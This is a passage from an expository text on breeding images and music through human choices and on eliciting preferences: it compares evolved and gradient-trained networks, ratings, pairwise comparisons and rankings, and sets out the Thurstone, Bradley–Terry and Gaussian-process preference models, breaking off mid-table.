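A computer can reproduce the Skull almost exactly with a different method, gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to all of a network's connection strengths to reduce the error. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) first rewrote the evolved network in the regular layers that suit gradient descent, without changing what it calculates. They then gave a second network of the same shape random connection strengths and trained it for 100,000 steps to copy the picture. The two skulls look the same, so any difference between the networks lies in how they draw the picture.

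The difference is visible when each unit's values across the picture are displayed as an image. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, such as drawing the left and right sides of the skull. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect one another.

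Varying the strength of one connection in the evolved network changed how wide the skull's mouth opened, and varying another made the skull wink. In an evolved picture of an apple, a single connection swung the stem from side to side. Varying single connections in the trained network distorted its skull in meaningless ways.

This matters to a judge because mutations are changes of this kind. She has something to choose between if fifteen mutated skulls have different jaws and eyes, but not if they are all smeared. Each judgement is therefore more useful when the network is well organised, which is valuable when the judge will make only a few hundred.

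Kumar and colleagues attribute the orderly networks mainly to the order of discovery. Someone liked a symmetrical shape early on, and everything bred from it could reuse that symmetry. They suggest that people's liking for regular shapes also helps, as does NEAT's practice of starting with small networks. They argue that large language models might have similar hidden disorder, but their experiments are about drawings.

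The evidence is limited even for drawings, because it comes from three pictures (the skull, a butterfly and the apple) and the researchers judged how orderly the networks were mostly by eye. They displayed examples chosen to show both methods at their best, but also published the full set. The disorder remained when they trained networks with a more common kind of unit, and when they looked at combinations of units instead of single ones.

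A harder problem is that the evolved and trained networks differ in other ways besides whether someone was aiming for a skull. The evolved network grew from a tiny one and has only 57 connections. The trained network began with every possible connection between neighbouring layers, and nothing in its training encouraged it to leave any unused. Woolley and Stanley's earlier experiment helps to separate the effect of having a target from these other differences, because its searches also started small and used NEAT, yet still produced bloated networks when they had a target. But that evidence comes only from the three easiest targets.

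Newer work has weakened the case against targets. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained networks to copy Picbreeder images with gradient descent. A second network tried to compress the first one's internal patterns, and the training rewarded the first for being easy to compress as well as for copying the image. The trained network produced a nearly identical butterfly, and its internal patterns were much more regular. Two of the researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the skull comparison, which had hinted that an orderly network might require an open-ended search. Sheppard and colleagues now suggest that it may not, as long as training towards a target also rewards order.

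### What different judges contribute

Comparing whole collections avoids the problem of selecting only famous successes. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models, AI systems that handle both pictures and text. In each session, a model looked at 100 pictures from the archive, started from one of them or from scratch, bred pictures for 20 generations and published the result. The researchers ran each version six times, with 2,000 sessions per run. They compared the results with the human archive and with an archive in which every choice was random.

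The models were nearly as good as people at breeding recognisable things. On a measure of how well the pictures covered 1,824 common objects, the human archive scored 0.089, the models' archive 0.087 and one made by random choice 0.080. But the models' archive was hardly more varied than the random one, scoring 0.614 against 0.612 on a measure of visual variety, while the human archive scored 0.681. The models kept branching from the same pictures and published many near-copies. People also seemed to make bigger jumps. One human lineage went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, whereas a model's route to a car passed through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

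Earle and colleagues then assigned the models personalities from a pool of 1,000, such as one searching for the dry red of terracotta. Visual variety rose to 0.665, and the variety of subjects rose slightly above that of the human archive. Noisy abstract patterns made up 10–20% of some of these archives. The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has since been replaced by several newer generations of models, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

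Neither the people nor the models had a shared target, so this study can't show whether targets do harm. It suggests that differences in taste are useful to a branching search. Someone obsessed with insects will change a picture in ways that someone who likes plain shapes never would, and both results stay available to everyone else.

### Breeding music by vote

DarwinTunes had to turn listeners' differing tastes into a single decision about each piece of music. MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, bred a population of short audio loops on a website. The program kept 100 loops at a time, and listeners rated them on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". According to Inside Science, whenever 20 loops had ratings, the program paired the best ten at random as parents and discarded the other ten. The offspring combined code from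 both parents with some random mutations, and the program then discarded the parents too.

Over 2,513 generations, the program created 50,480 loops, and 6,931 listeners gave 85,533 ratings. That is about 12 ratings per listener, too few for many people to have got tired. It is also fewer than two ratings per loop, so each loop's fate usually depended on one or two people, even though the project was presented as selection by the public.

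The music still improved. After about 2,500 generations, the researchers asked listeners to rate loops from different generations side by side. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that average appeal rose rapidly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. Side-by-side ratings are a much better test than the ratings listeners gave as the loops evolved, which could also have changed because listeners became more generous or more demanding over time.

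To find out whether the ratings had plateaued because the loops could get no better, the researchers measured two properties of the music, the clarity of its chords and the complexity of its rhythm. Both were associated with higher ratings, and both levelled off at about the same time as the ratings did. But they levelled off short of the combination that the researchers estimated would be most appealing, so the loops could still have improved.

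According to the analysis, the loops most likely stopped improving because of poor copying. The daughters differed too much from their parents, either because recombination separated parts that worked well together or because small mutations could ruin a good loop. In each generation, the listeners' choices raised the quality and the imperfect copying lowered it, until the two effects cancelled out.

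Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, wanted to fix this by changing the mutation and recombination rates. Collecting more ratings per loop might also have raised the plateau. With fewer than two ratings each, some excellent loops must have been discarded because they happened to be rated by someone who disliked them. Another remedy would have been to keep unaltered copies of the best loops. Picbreeder does this automatically, since a published image remains available after someone breeds from it.

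Collecting more ratings wouldn't solve the problem of conflicting tastes. Suppose half the listeners love an accordion tune and rate it 5, while the other half hate it and rate it 1. Its average is 3. A blander tune that gets 3 from one half and 4 from the other averages 3.5, so it survives instead. A tune that pleases the accordion-haters and annoys everyone else loses to the blander one for the same reason. The average accurately summarises the ratings, so a million more of them would only make the blander tune more certain to win. After enough rounds, the listeners may be left with a collection of music that none of them would choose to play.

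DarwinTunes may have avoided the worst of this because its listeners had similar tastes. The loops came to sound like electronic dance music, and Leroi suspected that the site had attracted many people who enjoyed it. If so, the experiment shows that pooled ratings can improve music for such an audience, but it is weaker evidence that pooling works when people disagree.

Voting can also be very slow. Secretan and colleagues describe the Living Image Project, which bred pictures from networks like Picbreeder's but created a new generation only after 300 votes. In 14 months it collected 8,346 votes and completed 25 generations, about as many as one person can complete in one long sitting. The voters had no way to coordinate, so those who saw the start of a face and those who saw the start of a flower could spend months undoing each other's work.

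### Drawing samples from people's preferences

Psychologists often want to know the full range of things that people associate with a word, not just the best example. For the category "happy face", this means finding many different happy faces, with the typical ones turning up most often. *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo* explains why the direct approaches are awkward. It can be hard to rate how good an example of a happy face each face is. Choosing the better of two examples is easier, but the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of faces, so 1,000 faces give 499,500 pairs.

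Markov chain Monte Carlo with People, which Adam Sanborn and Thomas Griffiths introduced in 2007, needs only a small fraction of those comparisons. The program shows the judge the current face x and a randomly altered version x′, and she chooses the better example. Her choice becomes the current face, and the program proposes a new alteration. The successive current faces form a chain in which each face depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it.

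To see what the chain produces, give each face a positive number w(x) for how strongly it attracts choices. The method assumes the Bradley–Terry rule, under which the judge picks each face with a probability proportional to its strength:

P(choose x′ over x) = w(x′) / (w(x) + w(x′)).

If g is the latent utility and the choice probability is a logistic function of differences in g, then the strength of face x is w(x) = e^(g(x)). Dividing each strength by the total Z gives a distribution over all the faces, π(x) = w(x)/Z. The claim is that the chain visits each face in proportion to π(x).

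Imagine a great many chains running at once, already distributed according to π. Let q be the probability that the program proposes x′ when the current face is x, and suppose it is equally likely to propose x when the current face is x′. The share of chains that move from x to x′ in one step is

π(x) · q · P(choose x′ over x) = q · w(x) · w(x′) / (Z · (w(x) + w(x′))).

Swapping x and x′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so just as many chains move from x′ to x as from x to x′. This is true of every pair, a condition called detailed balance, so the moves cancel out and the distribution doesn't change. If the proposals can eventually lead from any face to any other, a chain that starts somewhere else will also settle into this distribution.

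Suppose there are only two candidates, a warm photo with strength 3 and a cool one with strength 1, so the judge picks the warm photo 75% of the time. If 100 chains are split in the same proportions, 75 are on the warm photo and 25 on the cool one. On the next comparison, a quarter of the 75 switch to cool and three quarters of the 25 switch to warm. On average, 18.75 chains switch in each direction, so the expected proportions stay the same.

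This chain needs a judge who is sometimes inconsistent. If she always picked the candidate she liked better, which would be best for most searches, the chain would climb to a good photo and stay there. The chain can show that the warm photo is three times as strong only because she sometimes picks the other one. Her inconsistency also has to reflect how close the two candidates are. If she clicks at random on a fifth of the questions because she is bored, she will pick the warm photo 70% of the time instead of 75%, and her preference will appear weaker than it is. The chain alone can't distinguish boredom from indecision. The derivation also assumes that w doesn't change, so if it drifts, the chain's target distribution will keep changing.

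Several people can share a chain by taking turns, each starting from the face the last person chose. This preserves disagreement better than averaging does, but still blurs it. Suppose half of a large group gives a warm photo strength 9, an in-between one 3 and a cool one 1, and the other half reverses the strengths of the warm and cool photos. If a random member answers each question, either photo in a pair is equally likely to be chosen, so the chain spends a third of its time on each of the three photos. Running a separate chain for each person and pooling the results would give the in-between photo only 3/13, or 23%, and each of the others 38%. Sharing the chain makes the compromise look more popular than it is, although both favourites still appear regularly. Separate chains avoid this but require many more questions per person.

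### One slider at a time

A choice between two faces gives little information, and a chain that moves in small steps can be slow to reach the best examples. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison and colleagues, 2020) replaces the choice with a slider. The program fixes all but one of the candidate's settings, and the participant uses the slider to adjust the remaining one until the candidate best fits a description, such as "pleasant". The next participant receives the result and adjusts a different setting.

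The mathematics is similar. Suppose the participant leaves the slider at position v with a probability proportional to the strength of the resulting candidate:

P(v) = w(v, other settings) / Σᵤ w(u, other settings),

where the sum runs over all the positions u on the slider. This is the distribution that π gives for that setting once the others are fixed. If a candidate already comes from π, redrawing one of its settings in this way produces another candidate from π. Repeating the step for each setting in turn is a standard statistical method called Gibbs sampling. The assumption asks more of people than the Bradley–Terry rule does, because it concerns a whole range of positions at once. A participant who carefully looks for the single best position will give answers that are less spread out than the formula requires.

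Harrison and colleagues first compared the two methods on colours, and the slider method clearly did better. They then used it for musical chords, emotional speech and faces, and checked the results by having other people rate them. They also used the sliders to explore the latent variables of an image-generating network, the same kind of numbers that Bontrager and colleagues treated as genes.

The method can also combine judges by having several participants set the same slider from the same starting point, then passing on the average of their positions. Averaging cancels out some of the randomness in individual answers, so the chain wanders less and concentrates on the best candidates. With a large enough group, the method optimises rather than samples. Averaging suits a group whose answers differ mainly through noise, but it can produce a setting that nobody chose when participants want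 different things. For example, if half want a photo's warmth at 0.2 and the other half want it at 0.8, the mean is 0.5.

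## Rating, comparing or ranking: how the question is put

A program can ask a photo's owner to score one version of the photo, choose between two, or rank several. Many researchers avoid scores because they think people can judge which of two things is better more reliably than how good one thing is. Decent evidence supports this, but the advantage is often small, and some of it comes from collecting more judgements.

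### The forms of question

To rate a photo, the owner looks at one version and gives it a number, say from 1 to 5. A rating lets her report that everything so far is bad, which she can't do by picking the better of two bad photos. But she has to keep a scale in her head and apply it the same way throughout the search. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that people's scales differ even after careful training, and that one person's scale can change from day to day. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to score Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each expert's scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. When the owner is the sole judge, only changes in her own scale matter.

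In a comparison, a person looks at two versions of a photo and picks the one she prefers, so she doesn't need a rating scale. The program can't determine from her choice whether either version is any good. If she has no preference, she has to choose arbitrarily unless the program offers another answer.

Ranking four versions settles all six pairs among them. It also rules out cycles, because an order from first to fourth can't contain one. This makes the answers easier to model, but it can hide a cycle in the person's actual preferences. The buyer with three boxes of Christmas ornaments would have to put one of them first arbitrarily, and the program would have no record that the choice was arbitrary.

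Ranking is more work than choosing, so some researchers use best–worst scaling, in which the judge picks only the best and worst of four or five candidates. With five candidates, those two choices determine the order within seven of the ten pairs. Koyama and colleagues let the judge pick from a continuous range of versions, so one answer covers far more options than a pairwise comparison does.

In a ranking with distances, the judge can leave gaps between candidates to show how far apart they are. Ou and colleagues tested a version in which participants dragged candidates into a column of boxes labelled from "Terrible" to "Excellent". This amounts to rating several candidates at once while seeing their order. It gives the program the absolute judgements that a plain ranking lacks, but the judge again has to use the scale consistently from one screen to the next.

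### How much information an answer contains

An answer is more informative when there were many possible answers and the program couldn't predict which one it would get. If the program expects answer i with probability pᵢ, the average information in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

With k possible answers, the maximum is log₂ k, which the program gets only when all k are equally likely.

| Question | Possible answers | Maximum information |
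|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choose between two, ties allowed | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Pick the favourite of four | 4 | 2 bits |
| Rate one from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Pick the best and worst of four | 12 | 3.6 bits |
| Rank four strictly | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Rank four, ties allowed | 75 | 6.2 bits |

A comparison provides much less than one bit of information if its outcome is nearly certain. When the program gives one photo a 90% chance of winning, the expected gain is only 0.47 bits.

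Inconsistent answers reduce the information further. The chatbot users' repeated comparisons matched 68% of the time. If each answer has an independent probability e of being a mistake, two answers match with probability (1 − e)² + e², which equals 0.68 when e = 0.2. A comparison with a 20% error rate provides at most 0.28 bits about the underlying preference, so it takes almost four to provide as much information as one error-free answer.

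These maximums are a poor guide to which question to use. A slider with 101 positions has a higher maximum, 6.7 bits, than a strict ranking of four, but it reaches that figure only if the judge can reliably tell 101 levels of quality apart. The calculation also counts the order of the two worst photos as much as the order of the two best, although the order of the worst two is less useful when searching for the best photo.

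The time each question takes also matters. Judging from Ou and colleagues' fitted models, a typical participant took about 7 seconds to compare two photos and 22 seconds to rank four with distances. The same tasks took about 40 and 67 seconds with text summaries. Strict rankings took about as long as rankings with distances. At those speeds, comparisons provide at most about 8 bits a minute for photos and 1.5 for text, while strict rankings provide at most about 13 and 4. The gain from ranking is proportionally larger for text, probably because participants spend most of their time reading, and putting four summaries in order adds little.

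Ou and colleagues found that participants spent about 5.5 seconds per photo when ranking with distances and 3.4 seconds when comparing, a statistically significant difference. They nevertheless conclude that ranking takes no longer per item than comparing, which fits their text task but not their photo task.

### Ties and "I don't know"

An answer of "equally good" is evidence that two photos have about the same latent utility, which is useful if the optimiser's statistical model can represent ties. "I don't know" is not evidence of this, but Ou and colleagues suggest that an optimiser could respond to it by avoiding that part of the parameter space, or by exploring it more if the aim is to support creativity.

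People don't always separate ties from "I don't know", though. In the text task, participants who had to rank without ties ticked "I don't know" about six times as often as those who could rank with ties. Many of them presumably used it to say they had no preference. A program that offers only "I don't know" will therefore collect a mixture of ties and uncertainty.

Allowing ties also brings back the problem with rating scales to a lesser degree, because each judge has to decide how close counts as equal. In Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, some experts never declared a tie, while others declared ties for up to 25.7% of pairs. Experts who declared more ties agreed less with the rest of their panel, and the researchers suspect that too many ties hide real differences in quality.

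If a question has no "I don't know" option, people with no opinion still have to give an answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases where the same person gave different scores to identical chatbot answers. It classifies 57% of them as non-attitudes, meaning that the content gave people no plausible basis for a stable preference, and another 32% as cases where people could reasonably judge by more than one standard. In one of the latter, a person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. An "I don't know" option might catch some of the non-attitudes, but only if people notice that they have no opinion.

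### Six interfaces compared

Ou and colleagues' study is the most direct comparison of these questions inside a working search. Each participant used one of six interfaces:

1. rating one candidate on a slider
2. comparing two, with ties allowed
3. rating four on separate sliders
4. ranking four strictly
5. ranking four with ties allowed
6. ranking four with distances and ties

All six interfaces had an "I don't know" option. Thirty participants used each interface for photos and another 30 used it for text, after the researchers excluded 275 people for reasons such as answering implausibly fast.

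In both tasks, participants who rated one candidate at a time went through more rounds than those who compared two or rated four. This counts against single ratings, but each of their rounds showed only one candidate, so these participants did not necessarily see more candidates. Participants who ranked with distances typically took about seven rounds for text and nine for photos, which was not significantly different from comparisons. The optimiser took over only in the fifth round, so these results give limited evidence of how well it works with any kind of answer.

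Ranking with distances produced the most ties. A typical participant declared about seven per text, compared with two for those who only compared pairs. But a screen of four items contains six pairs, so participants who ranked had six times as many opportunities per round, and they declared fewer ties per pair than those who compared pairs. For photos, the counts were about nine and 0.6, so ranking with distances produced more ties even per pair. Participants who ranked photos this way also ticked "I don't know" less often than those who compared pairs or used the other rankings.

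The researchers recommend ranking with distances, or comparisons if speed is the priority. Their best evidence comes from the photo task, where participants who ranked with distances gave the candidates higher scores than those who used sliders. The optimiser also inferred higher latent utilities from rankings with distances than from comparisons or the other rankings. Participants who ranked with distances felt they had given clearer feedback, at 83 out of 100 compared with 69 for comparisons.

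The text task doesn't support the recommendation nearly as well. Scores were higher than with a single slider, but not significantly higher than with four. The inferred utilities didn't differ significantly from those of the other two rankings and were lower than those from comparisons.

Even the photo results are hard to interpret, because utilities inferred from different interfaces may not be on the same scale. Choices reveal only differences in utility, so each model needs some convention for the zero and the unit. An optimiser that gets six pairs per round may also infer more extreme utilities than one that gets a single pair, even if both have found equally good photos. Participants' own scores may not be comparable either, since some people moved a slider and others dragged photos into labelled boxes.

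The optimisers also differed. The slider interfaces used ordinary Bayesian optimisation, and the comparisons used a method designed for pairs. The rankings used a version of the pairwise method adapted to fit one Gaussian process to the ranks and a second to the utilities inferred by the first. All of the optimisers beat random search on artificial test problems, but this doesn't show that they were equally good at using people's answers.

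The researchers also measured the results directly, using length and overlap with a human-written summary for text, and changes in brightness and colour for photos. Across both tasks, they compared ranking with distances to another interface 50 times on these measures. Four of the differences were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce two or three. The measures are crude, and a change in brightness is not necessarily an improvement, but they give little reason to think that ranking with distances led to better results.

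Participants' estimated satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two methods. Ranking with distances scored 65 out of 100 for text and 60 for photos, compared with 69 and 58 for comparisons. A more convincing test would show people the final photos from several interfaces, without labels, and ask which they preferred. Ranking with distances seems a reasonable choice for photos if the judge doesn't mind the extra time per screen, but it hasn't been shown to be better than comparisons.

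### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

When a search relies on one judge, the most relevant evidence is whether the same person gives the same answers again. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* (Burton, Burton et al., 2019) tested this with photographs of faces. In one experiment, 332 people judged the distinctiveness of 30 faces twice, at least three days apart. Half rated each face from 1 to 9, and half picked the most and least distinctive faces from sets of five. The correlation between a person's first and second scores averaged 0.66 for best–worst choices and 0.53 for ratings. When 202 other people judged trustworthiness, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.63 respectively.

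However, participants rated each face only once per session, while each face appeared in five or six of the best–worst questions. If one rating has a test–retest correlation of r, averaging two ratings with independent errors should raise it to 2r/(1 + r). This would raise 0.53 to 0.69 and 0.63 to 0.77, level with the best–worst scores. The formula is optimistic, because participants who rate a face twice may remember their first answer, but part of the best–worst advantage probably comes from seeing each face more often.

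*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) reports a similar advantage for best–worst scaling in judging how positive or negative words and phrases are. It used about 32,000 annotations for each method and checked how well the scores from one random half of the annotations matched those from the other. Again, each best–worst annotation covered four terms and each rating only one.

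Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, found that ratings can be just as repeatable as comparisons. People judged how acceptable English sentences sounded, then judged them again after a short distracting task. For 150 pairs of sentences, the researchers checked whether each method led to the same conclusion both times about which sentence was more acceptable. The conclusion changed for 11 pairs with five-point ratings, and for 26 with scores based on how often people chose a sentence over a random alternative. The 26 fell to 12 when the researchers analysed the same choices with a statistical model that took account of which sentences each one was compared with. The differences between methods narrowly missed statistical significance, so they don't prove that ratings are better, but they do suggest that how comparisons are analysed can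 matter as much as the choice to use them.

A small recent test also found ratings fairly stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot answers were, then rated the same pairs again after a substantial delay. They gave the same rating on a five-point scale in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity. But similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference.

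Many other studies measure whether different people agree, which matters more to a magazine than to the owner of one photo. In Zhao and colleagues' study, experts both rated and compared the same paintings. Agreement between their rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts had reference paintings for each score, so the rating method wasn't an especially weak one. However, they always did the ratings first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them.

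The gain also required far more expert time, about 108 hours for the comparisons compared with about 7 for the ratings. Rankings from three experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with the full panel's ratings, while one expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the full panel's comparisons. The three sets of ratings took about an hour and a half in total, and the one set of comparisons took seven hours. Collecting ratings from more judges may therefore be better where more judges are available, but this isn't possible when the only judge is the photo's owner.

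In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) found smaller advantages. Professional translators either marked the errors in one translation at a time or chose the better of two. Choosing raised agreement only from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English, and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German, where 1 is perfect agreement. Marking errors with both translations in view raised it further, to 0.251 and 0.359, so seeing the alternatives side by side may help more than simplifying the answer.

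*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% agreement when eight people chose which of two captions fitted its image better. But the pairs differed by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale, which made most choices easy. Agreement was 90% for captions of the same image, where the average gap was 1.16 points. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparisons improved agreement for some raters and reduced it for others.

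Comparisons aren't always faster either. Minni and colleagues' participants took about 9.5 seconds per comparison and 10.2 per rating. They report a much larger saving for paintings, with 10 seconds per comparison and 27 per rating. But 50 paintings need only 50 ratings, while comparing every pair would take 1,225 comparisons. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 sets of comparisons, mostly from several judges each, and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough, so not every pair has to be compared. Each comparison involves two items, so the 50 paintings would need 250 comparisons, still five times the number of ratings.

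Rating and comparing can also lead to different preferences. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, the rank correlation between scores from comparisons and from ratings was only about 0.45. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that people's ratings and rankings of the same chatbot answers often conflicted. People who ranked the answers explained their choices by pointing to differences, for instance that one answer was "a bit unnatural" next to the other. People who rated them mostly explained what was good about each answer.

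Studies that use language models as judges have mixed results on whether comparing answers works better than scoring them. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features misled the models more easily when they chose between two answers than when they scored each one separately. But in *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), a scale built from five models' comparisons matched human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points better than direct scores did.

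Comparisons draw attention to differences, which could be a drawback for the photo's owner. She may reject a version because its sky looks slightly dull next to a brighter one, even though she will hang the finished picture on its own and might never have noticed. Occasionally asking her to rate the current favourite, shown alone, would be an easy way to check for this.

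## Turning choices into scores

A comparison shows which of two photos the owner chose. To search, the program has to estimate how good each photo is, including photos she has never seen, and for that it needs a model of how people answer. The two standard models both assume that the owner has a latent utility for each photo and that her answers reflect it with some noise.

### Thurstone's model

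In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that people give different answers about the same pair on different occasions. He concluded that a person's impression of the same thing varies. A handwriting sample looks a little better one day and a little worse the next, and a judge picks whichever of two samples looks better at that moment.

Write uA and uB for the latent utilities of photos A and B. In the simplest version of the model, the owner's momentary impressions of them are

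a = uA + eA and b = uB + eB,

where the errors eA and eB are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. She picks A if a is greater than b. The difference a − b is also normal, with mean uA − uB and variance σ² + σ² = 2σ², so

P(A over B) = Φ((uA − uB) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the gap in utility is 1 and σ is 1, she picks A with probability Φ(0.71), or about 0.76. The formula also works backwards. If she picks A in 76% of many repeats, the gap is about one unit.

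Thurstone's full law lets the two errors be correlated. An owner in a generous mood may see both photos as better than usual, and the shared part of the error cancels when she compares them. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls from 2 to 1 and the probability rises to Φ(1), or 0.84. This may be why comparisons are steadier than ratings. Contrast has the opposite effect, since a very good photo can make the one beside it look worse. Thurstone thought contrast would be slight for complicated things such as handwriting and children's drawings, and he set the correlation to zero partly to keep the arithmetic manageable.

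He defined the scale so that impressions would be normally distributed on it, rather than claiming to have discovered that they were. He called the scale "at best an artificial construct".

### The Bradley–Terry model

Under the Bradley–Terry rule, which Markov chain Monte Carlo with People relies on, a photo of strength wA beats one of strength wB with probability wA / (wA + wB). With w = e^u, this is the same as

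P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB))).

A gap of 1 now gives a probability of 0.73. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, but Ernst Zermelo had already used it to rate chess players in 1928 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

One of their many routes begins with noisy impressions, as Thurstone did, but gives the noise a Gumbel distribution. The probability that the impression of A falls below x is then exp(−wA e^(−x)), and likewise for B. To find the chance that A wins, multiply the density of A's impression at x by the probability that B's is lower, and add up over all x. With t = e^(−x), this becomes

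P(A over B) = ∫₀^∞ wA e^(−(wA + wB)t) dt = wA / (wA + wB).

The two kinds of noise correspond to different assumptions about perception. An impression will be roughly normal if it is the average of many small stimuli, and often roughly Gumbel if it is the strongest of them.

It's hard to say which story suits photographs, but the choice makes little practical difference. The models give different probabilities for a gap of 1 mostly because their units differ. With σ = 1.2 instead of 1, Thurstone's probabilities are within one percentage point of Bradley and Terry's for every gap. Bradley's review of the field, *Paired Comparisons* (1982), also reports that the two models give very similar results in applications.

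Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons. The fitted strengths of versions 1 to 4 were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. Version 1 beat version 2 in 28 of their 140 comparisons, and the model predicted 24. A standard test found no sign of a bad fit overall. Nobody had compared versions 3 and 4 with each other, but their strengths imply that version 3 would win 62% of the time. The main benefit of turning choices into scores is that every answer also gives information about pairs the judge hasn't seen.

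### Rankings and ties

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The owner picks her favourite from the whole set, then her favourite of what remains, and so on. For three photos,

P(A, then B, then C) = wA / (wA + wB + wC) × wB / (wB + wC).

With strengths of 3, 2 and 1, this ranking has a probability of 3/6 × 2/3, or one third.

Breaking the ranking into three comparisons and treating them as independent misstates the probabilities. If the photos are equally good, three independent comparisons have eight equally likely outcomes. Six are rankings and two are cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so a quarter of the probability goes to outcomes that no ranking can produce.

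Plackett–Luce rests on Luce's choice axiom, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same regardless of the other options. This leads to poor predictions when candidates are similar. Suppose the owner likes a warm photo and a cool one equally, and the program adds a near-copy of the warm one. The model predicts that she will pick one of the warm photos two thirds of the time, though she would probably still pick warm about half the time. A search constantly shows near-copies as it closes in on a good photo. Thurstone's approach can handle them if the model gives the two warm photos correlated errors.

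Ties require a threshold. Suppose the owner answers "equally good" unless her two impressions differ by more than δ, the just-noticeable difference. Then

P(A over B) = Φ((uA − uB − δ) / (√2 σ)),

and the same formula with A and B exchanged gives the chance that B wins. Whatever is left is the probability of a tie. With a gap of 1, σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, A wins 64% of the time, B wins 14%, and 22% of the answers are ties. Bradley describes a logistic version of this threshold from 1967, and a rival from 1970 in which the probability of a tie is proportional to √(wA wB). He regards the choice between them as a matter of taste, because they give similar results.

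Thurstone saw the just-noticeable difference as a by-product of inconsistent judgements rather than a fixed limit, so he thought enough repeated comparisons could reveal any difference, however small. With σ = 1, a gap of 0.1 makes the better photo win 53% of the time. Distinguishing that from a coin toss would take well over a thousand comparisons, so someone editing a holiday photo could not detect the difference in practice.

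### What the answers cannot fix

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, because the probabilities stay the same if you add 10 to every score or double every score along with σ. A photo with a score of 2 is therefore not twice as good as one with a score of 1, and scores from two judges aren't on a common scale unless something else links them. To set the scale, Thurstone gave one item a score of zero and used the spread of its impressions as the unit. Bradley makes the strengths add up to 1.

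Estimating the size of a gap also depends on the judge making mistakes. If she always picks A over B, we learn only that uA is greater than uB. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, note that any rescaling of the scores that keeps the candidates in order represents a consistent judge equally well. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability that A beats B keeps rising as the gap grows, so the gap that best fits her answers is infinite.

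Hamilton and colleagues give the condition for finite scores. For every way of splitting the candidates into two groups, each group must contain a candidate that has beaten one in the other group. If a judge answers a few questions without contradicting herself, her answers never meet this condition. The program therefore needs another assumption to keep the scores finite, which a Gaussian process supplies.

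### Scores for photos nobody has seen

*Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) combined Thurstone's formula with the assumption that similar candidates have similar utilities. For example, suppose a photo has only a brightness slider, and its owner has made two comparisons, preferring a setting of 0.5 to both 0.2 and 0.8.

The prior describes what the program assumes before any answers. Every setting has an expected score of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between the scores of settings x and y is

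k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / (2ℓ²)).

With ℓ = 0.3, the correlation is 0.61 between neighbouring settings and 0.14 between the settings 0.2 and 0.8. This prior makes very large scores improbable, which prevents infinite gaps between scores.

The likelihood is the probability of the answers given the scores. Here it is the product of two Thurstone terms,

Φ((u(0.5) − u(0.2)) / (√2 σ)) × Φ((u(0.5) − u(0.8)) / (√2 σ)).

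Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, up to a constant factor. The posterior is the updated probability of every possible set of scores. It has no convenient formula, so Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. They prove that finding the peak is a convex problem, so the program can do it reliably.

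With σ = 0.5, the estimated score at any brightness x works out as

u(x) ≈ 0.63 × [2k(x, 0.5) − k(x, 0.2) − k(x, 0.8)].

Each win adds a bump to the curve around the winner, and each loss subtracts one around the loser.

| Brightness | What the owner did | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | rejected it | 0.05 |
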